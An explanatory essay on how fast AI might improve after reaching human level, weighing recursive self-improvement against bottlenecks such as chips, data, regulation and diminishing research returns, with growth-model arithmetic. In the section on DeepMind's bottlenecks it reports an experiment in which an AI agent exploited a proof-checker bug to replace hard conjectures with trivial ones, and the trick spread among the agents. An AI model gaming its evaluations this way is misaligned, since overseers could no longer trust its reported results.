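# How fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and what would slow it

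## What is meant by human-level AI and by a fast or slow takeoff

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI that can do practically all the cognitive tasks a skilled human can. It does not need a body. Superintelligence is an AI, or a collective of AIs, more capable than large human organisations across most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether it would take weeks, years or decades.

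The case for a fast takeoff starts from the fact that AI research is cognitive work. An AI that can do the job of a skilled human can do the job of a skilled AI researcher, so it can help build a better AI, which can in turn help build an even better one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. But AI research also requires chips, electricity, data and money, and a developer or government may refuse to deploy a new system until somebody has shown that it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended.

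### One worker, many copies or a whole organisation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, collects eight competing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's refers to "most economically valuable work". Some expert surveys ask about systems that can do most professions as well as a typical human, and a stricter definition requires the system to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts vary widely with the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap as a framing effect. But full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work, which would account for some of the gap, though surely not all of it.

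*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A skilled human is a better benchmark for studying takeoff, because the median human cannot do AI research. Current models already beat people at many things, so under either definition, the first AI to reach human level at its weakest tasks will be far above it at others.

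A more awkward ambiguity is whether "human level" describes a single copy of an AI or all of its copies together, which can number a million. A company that trains an AI as good as a human engineer can run as many copies as its chips allow, each with the same skills and memories. Genewein and colleagues list further advantages that grow with computing power: an AI can take in several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person can, think faster on faster hardware, and pass what one copy has learned directly to the others.

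Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes tasks that AI could readily perform from tasks that it could readily automate. To perform a task, an AI only has to be good enough at it, but automating the task also requires enough computing power to run a copy in place of each person who now does it.

A large enough population of AI copies would resemble a research organisation, and Genewein and colleagues use such an organisation to set the threshold for superintelligence. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If a laboratory could run 50,000 copies of a human-level AI at ten times human speed, and the copies cooperated as well as the best human teams, they would come close to this threshold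 on their first day. The length of the takeoff would then depend mostly on how soon the laboratory could get enough chips to run them.

Copies may not add up in this way. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that some recent models of self-improving AI describe growth in the amount of AI labour but not in the intelligence of each worker. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming smarter. Below, "human level" refers to what one copy can do, and the number of copies is a separate matter that depends on computing power.

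### Where the question comes from

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord observes that the argument relies on repetition, with each AI building a successor that is better at building than itself. However, Good's premises allow each round to take a day or a decade, and to bring a smaller gain than the last. The argument also begins with a machine already far above human level, so it leaves out the progress from human level to that point, which later writers argue about most.

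Much of the later debate has been about how long this improvement would take. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools so good at improving one another that it will keep them to itself until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe it. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to do that. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s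 it had lost most of its funding, and it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool gets 50 per cent better but accounts for only 5 per cent of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 per cent, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25 per cent. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste, but he could not improve the part of the brain that comes up with good arguments, whereas an AI working on its own design could improve the equivalent part of itself. Yudkowsky also doubted that numbers make up for quality. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's,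 but four chimpanzees do not equal one human. Hanson answered that the economy is already full of growth factors that reinforce one another, and that those loops do not make it accelerate. The two also argued about whether a single project could outrun the rest of the world. That is a different question from speed, though a very fast takeoff would make such a lead more likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as

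rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort grows tenfold while the remaining problems become ten times harder, the system keeps improving at the same rate. The equation is true by definition, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because success would attract money and people, and then because the AI would reach a "crossover" after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall. He therefore concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one lasting decades or centuries.

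The guide finds the argument unpersuasive, particularly about the distance to crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic against Engelbart. A project that depends on the rest of the world for most of its inputs gains little from its own improvements, however clever they are, and Bostrom's chapter does not show that an AI project would soon stop depending on outside inputs.

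In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that can be checked against economic statistics. In the version reproduced by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff would be the fastest world economic growth in history, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, output takes more than 23 years to double.

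The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can perfectly replace human workers and AI output triples every year. Measured against human output, it might go from 1 per cent to 4, 11, 33 and then 100 per cent. The next year it reaches 300 per cent, and total output doubles from two units to four. Total output had already grown from about one unit to two over the previous four years, which is a complete doubling if human output also grew a little. The takeoff therefore still counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1 per cent of the world economy to three quarters of it in five years. Many people in this debate use "slow" to mean smooth, without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage and argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time.

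### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in impact

Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how quickly a machine's abilities rise, and Christiano by the shape of the curve of world output. Davidson, in the Open Philanthropy report, measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He chose this period, which ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins, because he thought the larger disagreement was about the approach to human level. His median estimate for the period was about three years, and his best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year.

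The definitions can give quite different results for the same events. In one imaginary history, a laboratory builds human-level AI in January and superintelligence in September, but regulations and a lack of factories delay its use elsewhere. World output then grows by 20 per cent a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles it, and only afterwards doubles in a single year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate because it took months, while Christiano would call it slow because of the four-year doubling. By Davidson's measure, the takeoff was more or less over in January, and its length depends on when AI could first automate a fifth of the tasks.

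Here "takeoff" means the rise in capability from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one lasts several years or more, so the January-to-September case is fast. Bostrom's categories are too coarse for the present dispute because much of it falls inside his moderate one. Positions range from Davidson's guess of under a year to the "persistent bottleneck" view, described by Sarma and colleagues, that a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence.

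Davidson's summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the rise in AI's abilities, from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's effects on the world. Earlier writers often did not separate the two. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allowed takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work, and those dates might be decades apart. The usual precedent for such a gap is electricity, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gap could be shorter for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a capable enough AI might help remove the obstacles to its own use.

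Either takeoff could be fast without the other. In the imaginary laboratory, capability rises quickly while the economy hardly changes, which worries some researchers because outsiders would see so little of it. If AI instead improved only modestly each year but every firm adopted each improvement within weeks, the economy might change quickly without any leap in capability. The distinction matters for arguments that scarce resources would slow a takeoff. A shortage of robots or a slow licensing process delays impact directly, but it delays capability only where AI research needs what is being held up, such as a new chip factory.

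### Effective compute

Forecasters often start from computing power because they can measure it. They usually use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's score with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and so has the effective compute of the same chips.

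Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from the trends of the past decade or longer. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. These multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold a year. Hardware and investment by themselves give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing that went into the largest training runs. The algorithmic figure is softer. One estimate they cite puts it at 6, which would raise the product to 22.5.

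On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 45 per cent of this growth, investment 38 per cent and hardware 17 per cent. The growth in investment cannot last, because ten years at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending almost ten-thousandfold. If investment stayed flat, hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5 times a year. If all the trends held for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold, enough to replace each AI copy running today with more copies than there are people on Earth.

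How much this would increase ability is unknown. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold annual growth in effective compute yields one step a year, so progress is steady rather than explosive. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year, which would be an explosion. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. Researchers track ability more directly with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Sarma and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

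## The case that a human-level AI would be held back by scarce resources

An AI that can do a researcher's job still needs chips to run its experiments on, and somebody has to make those chips, power them and pay for them. Many sceptics of a fast takeoff start from this point. The fullest academic version of their case comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Reduced to its premises, the argument from scarce resources runs as follows:

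1. A human-level AI is at first no better at AI research than a good human researcher.
2. To get stronger, it needs more chips, data, money, energy, materials, robots and permission.
3. The supply of these grows at the pace of industry and institutions.
4. Cleverness cannot replace them quickly.
5. So AI improves slowly after it reaches human level.

Thorstad doubts that there will be a singularity, in which self-improving AIs quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than anyone has offered. Even if he is right, a fast takeoff could happen, because an AI could fall well short of that level and still outperform every large human organisation within a year.

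### One researcher or a hundred thousand

An AI that is only as good as a good researcher overall would have an unusual mix of strengths. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which each new version of the company's model Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

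Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic cut off records of real research sessions at a decision, asked models for the next step, and had a second Claude compare each proposal with what the researcher did. Mythos Preview had the better idea 64 per cent of the time when the researcher then took a detour, but when the researcher's move was strong, the models had a better one only about 20 per cent of the time. If this kind of judgement is the last skill to reach human level, the first AI that has it will be far better than people at much of the rest of the work.

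The number of copies probably matters more. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained a human-level AI can afterwards run a great many copies. As an illustration, suppose the training run takes 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The machines then perform

10²⁷ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

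If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to work at human speed, the same machines can run just over 115,000 copies. Nobody knows how many operations a copy would need. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a 2023 forum post, estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁶ operations a second on ordinary chips, which would reduce the number of copies to about 11,500.

Most published estimates are higher. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company that could train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. *Counting AGIs* quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human equivalents. The research group Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), estimated about 7 million "digital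 workers" by comparing the text that OpenAI's models could process in a day with what a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. That estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, which did not include most of a researcher's job.

A laboratory can also run fewer copies of an AI at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In raw thinking time, that equals 50 million people.

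There is good reason to discount these numbers. Forethought warns that the first AI to match human experts may have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. At a thousand seconds to one, the 115,000 copies in the example would do the work of 115 people. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would take three years to make up the difference, or less if the AI's own research sped up progress.

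Copies also help only as far as they can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the methods for doing this, such as Anthropic's teams of AI agents, as a technology that itself has to be developed. In the past, a lack of researchers and equipment usually held research back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Coordination might become the bigger obstacle if the number of researchers suddenly grew a hundredfold. Faster copies would reduce this problem, because one fast researcher does not have to coordinate with anybody.

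Copies of an AI researcher would also take up chips that a laboratory could use for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use about 60 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. It argues that, because experiments limit how much research gets done, a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of its best people.

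This seems too strong. Researchers also write code, hunt for faults and interpret results, and a laboratory would gain from extra help with all of that. In the example, 1 per cent of the machines would run about 1,150 copies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) puts the workforce of each leading American laboratory in the single-digit thousands, so those copies would add noticeably to the staff. The claim that a human-level AI starts out as one more good researcher is therefore misleading, because it describes a single copy and the laboratory could run many.

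### Doing more with the same resources

Better software can also make an AI stronger on the chips it already has. Forethought cites a study in which OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months. These gains are the main objection to the premise that progress needs more of everything. But laboratories were adding chips and researchers at the same time, so the gains do not show that software would improve as fast if the stock of chips stopped growing.

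There must also be some limit to what software can get out of a given machine. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* compares this to video games. Each new generation of consoles gave programmers room for better games, and within a few years they had used most of it. No programmer could make an Atari 2600 run a modern game engine. Thorstad similarly suspects that algorithms people have studied for decades may already be close to the best achievable. But nobody knows how far today's AI software is from its limit, and a single undiscovered algorithm could make existing chips far more productive.

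The supply of hardware is a firmer constraint. To make more and better chips, companies must mine materials, build factories and their equipment, and generate and distribute a lot of energy. Thorstad accepts that AI might speed up each of these, but he finds it implausible that all of them would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. New chips take months or years to arrive after being ordered.

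One laboratory's supply can nevertheless grow much faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) finds that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, and identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies most likely to absorb more of it. A laboratory that went from a tenth of the world's AI chips to half would have five times as many, without any new factories. This would take time, because *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimated in 2023 that only about a tenth of the suitable chips were available to rent. Once a laboratory has half of the chips, its share can at most double, and after that its supply can grow only as fast as the world's.

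Money can't easily speed up regulatory approval. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new treatments would still depend on how fast the US drug regulator approves them, until it changes its procedures. Cowen thinks such human bottlenecks, which also include slow adopters and workers who hate AI, become more important as AI becomes more productive.

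Davidson replies that abundant intelligence could find ways around these limits. An AI might develop a very reliable way to check drugs without human trials, which could persuade regulators to change their rules or patients to buy the drugs in countries that allow it. Even if the trials still took years, an AI built in 2035 might bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. Drug approval has little to do with building better AI, but the example shows that the premise about cleverness holds only if the old way of doing something stays slow and the AI fails to find a quicker way to the same result.

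### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the arithmetic of a process that speeds up unevenly. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and the whole is about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99 per cent of the work by the same factor, the project takes 1.99 days, which is about 50 times faster. Even if the accelerated part took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 10 times in the first case and 100 times in the second.

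*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI eventually makes AI research 2,000 times faster. In its example, AI research consists of some 200 activities, from cleaning data to designing tests, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI gives almost no help with ten of them, at least 1 per cent of the work continues at human pace, and research as a whole can become at most 100 times faster.

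A commenter on the post answered that a human-level AI can by definition do all 200 activities as well as a person. If it also works 30 times as fast, it does even its worst activities 30 times as fast. The commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no equipment, and argued that mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times faster if a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians worked at a thousand times human speed. The post's author agreed that the point about Amdahl's law had rested mainly on misunderstanding the scenario's milestones.

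Amdahl's law therefore matters most before AI reaches human level, while people still do part of the work. Anthropic has already encountered this problem. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its systems, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. Once AI reaches human level, any remaining bottleneck has to be something other than human thought, such as an experiment that takes a week to run. The sceptical argument then depends on chips and other physical inputs, and on any checks that people insist on doing themselves.

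The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change which tasks they do. If an AI chose experiments that were three times as informative, a laboratory would learn three times as much each week even if each experiment took as long as before. The commenter guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as a typical one, and that a sufficiently superhuman AI might do a hundred times better still. That extrapolates well beyond anything observed. How far thinking can replace chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution.

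### Slower, stopped or merely limited

Sceptics often move between the claim that a scarce resource would be a friction, which slows growth, and the much stronger claim that it would be a strict bottleneck, which caps output however much everything else increases. Thorstad first argues that if some bottlenecks remain, self-improvement "will slow", and later concludes that a single one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His examples, such as mines, factories and power supply, mostly support the weaker claim, because all of them can grow.

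The same obstacle can also change from one kind to the other. Human code review caps a laboratory's output as long as people have to read every line. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check each proposed change first, and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The cap would disappear if people came to trust such a reviewer fully, but until then it holds no matter how many copies of the AI are writing code.

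A limit on how far AI can improve is different from a limit on how fast it improves. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that an AI could improve itself forever and still get almost nowhere. If it starts at a level of 1, gains half a unit, and then gains half as much each time, it goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 but never reaches 2. This ceiling doesn't determine how quickly the AI approaches it. If each round took a week, the AI would be about 94 per cent of the way from 1 to 2 after four weeks. A shortage of chip factories, by contrast, slows growth without setting any particular ceiling.

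Thorstad's example of world population shows that growth can be fast for decades even if it has a limit. A famous 1960 model implied an infinite population by 2026, whereas forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion. But it grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and anyone who predicted slow growth in 1900 because the Earth is finite would have been wrong for the whole century.

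Thorstad's better evidence for a slow rate comes from performance. A survey he cites found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. These results depend on the scale used to measure performance, though. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

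Even if AI progress slows down, it may start so fast that the takeoff is over before the slowdown matters. Forethought works through a case in which AI software first doubles in capacity in a month and each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capacity grows 32-fold in 300 days even though progress slows throughout. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) also accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Defending that position requires showing that growth is slow in calendar time, not just that it is slowing. The step from slowing growth to a slow takeoff is the weakest in the argument from scarce resources, because all four premises could be true and the takeoff could still last less than a year.

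### DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

The fullest recent inventory of possible obstacles comes from Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They list seven, together with what might counter each.

| Possible bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Synthetic data, simulations and learning by trial and error; methods that need less data |
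| Economic and natural resources | Investment, chips, energy, sites and rare earths cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large building programmes |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks prove insufficient, even with later additions | Research into extensions and replacements, with help from existing AI |
| Research gets harder | Easy discoveries run out, and further ones need more effort or larger experiments | AI that chooses better hypotheses and costs less to run |
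| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Many copies working together; learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test general ability above human level quickly and reliably | AI that writes tests and assists human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits on AI | Commercial, military and international competition |

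Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each of these would stop progress for years or only slow it. They lean towards thinking that a shortage of data would only slow it, because a laboratory with more computing power can generate more data. They think cost could become a major bottleneck if progress comes mostly from larger systems, but may hardly matter if it comes from better algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues are also fairly relaxed about research getting harder, one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt. He notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Similarly, the chip industry needs about 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a laboratory could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips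 from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Thorstad answers that the problems are hard whoever works on them, and that a larger workforce would use up the easy discoveries sooner. Both points are correct, so the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

The evaluation problem looks more serious. An AI cannot reliably improve itself if nobody can tell which version is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott. Faster self-improvement would give such errors more chances to spread before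 a person noticed.

The abstraction barrier is the most speculative of the seven. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton could have arrived at general relativity. If AI has to find new concepts by testing them against the physical world, its progress might be limited by the speed of laboratory science.

Only three of the seven are shortages in the argument's sense: data, economic and natural resources, and permission. The others concern what researchers know how to do. A laboratory with unlimited chips, energy and money could still lack a good test of superhuman ability, so takeoff could be slow even if resources were plentiful.

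### What software research needs at once and what it needs later

The resources in the argument would run short at different times. A laboratory that improved AI only through software would need some of them from the first day, but could go months or years without more of the others.

Chips are the most immediate need. Experiments, training runs and copies of the AI all need the same chips, and until more arrive the laboratory can only reallocate the ones it has. Data could also run short early, at least for skills that an AI cannot practise in simulation or check automatically. Progress on those skills may also depend on how quickly the AI can gather information from the world. A company does not have to win over customers before it uses a model in its own research, but it might still need permission early on, because its safety rules or a government could require tests before each new model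 takes over that work.

Energy and money become constraints somewhat later, when a laboratory wants to expand. Until it adds chips, it needs little more electricity than it already uses, and its largest bills are for machines it already has. Materials, factories and robots become constraints last, because they matter mainly for making the next generation of chips and the power stations to run them. Anthropic expects that if AI took over all AI research, progress would depend on the available computing power and on how quickly the AI found ways to use it more efficiently. It also thinks that chip production or the electricity grid could turn out to be the real constraint.

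Scarce resources are a weaker objection to rapid progress in the first months after human-level AI than to rapid progress over many years. If better software on existing chips were enough to reach superintelligence, the time it takes to build a chip factory would not affect the length of the takeoff.

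## When AI research by AI sustains its own acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, while the stock of chips stays the same. This happens only if the supply of AI research grows faster than the problems get harder.

The Forethought report on automated AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory that runs a single AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, four AIs need four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then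 one and a half, then a little over one, and progress accelerates. Progress accelerates only when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

### Jones's equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation from the theory of economic growth. Earlier theories implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries did not fit this, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI, its central equation is

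rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles, assuming the amount of research labour stays the same.

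With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down if β is above zero. Steady growth needs a growing workforce, which is why Jones concluded that long-run economic growth depends on things like population growth. A country cannot produce more scientists just by having more ideas.

An AI laboratory can. If it runs its AI researchers on a fixed amount of computing power, C, then doubling their efficiency doubles how many of them it can run, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

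rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant. So as efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. Because r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, researchers can estimate it from the period when people did all the work.

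Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes four months. Ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, then take the following times:

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | Same length | 4 months | 40 months |
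| −0.2 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

The starting speed matters as much as the sign of λ − β. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, the slowing case would complete all ten doublings in about 20 months, sooner than the accelerating case in the table. The pace also depends on the values of λ and β, not just their ratio r. With a first doubling of four months, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give ten doublings in 23 months, while λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 give them in 30 months, although r is 1.5 in both cases.

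If the accelerating case continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 31 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, but the equation can still describe much of the growth before that point. He shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity, for example if the rate of progress is proportional to A × log A. In Jones's equation, accelerating growth always reaches infinity, but only because of the form of the equation.

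*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition, in which the exponents can change over time. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by more than 1 per cent, counting every route by which efficiency feeds back into research. In Jones's equation, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises that rate by 1 − β per cent directly and by λ per cent through the extra AI labour, so the total exceeds 1 per cent exactly when λ exceeds β.

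### Estimating the returns to software research

When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. That makes r about 4, though they warn that the figure is very uncertain because most programmers do not work on better algorithms.

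Eth and Davidson's best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and compared this with the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's estimates for several other kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

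| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1. Eth and Davidson think the figure for image recognition is too low for AI as a whole, because it covers only the efficiency of training. Developers also improve models after training and make them run faster, and these gains might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4. If r were 3 and the first doubling took one month, the next four would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

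However, all of these data come from decades in which computers kept getting faster. Each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms that had been impractical before, which gave them a new supply of easy discoveries. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not have this supply. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether an explosion would happen. The size of this correction is the weakest part of their estimate, because no one has watched a field of AI research continue for years without better computers.

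### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns these estimates into a forecast. The forecast starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company adds no chips and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They then simulate the next few years many times, drawing the uncertain quantities from ranges they consider plausible.

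They estimate r in steps, starting from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| New hardware no longer opens up easy discoveries | 1.7 |
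| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

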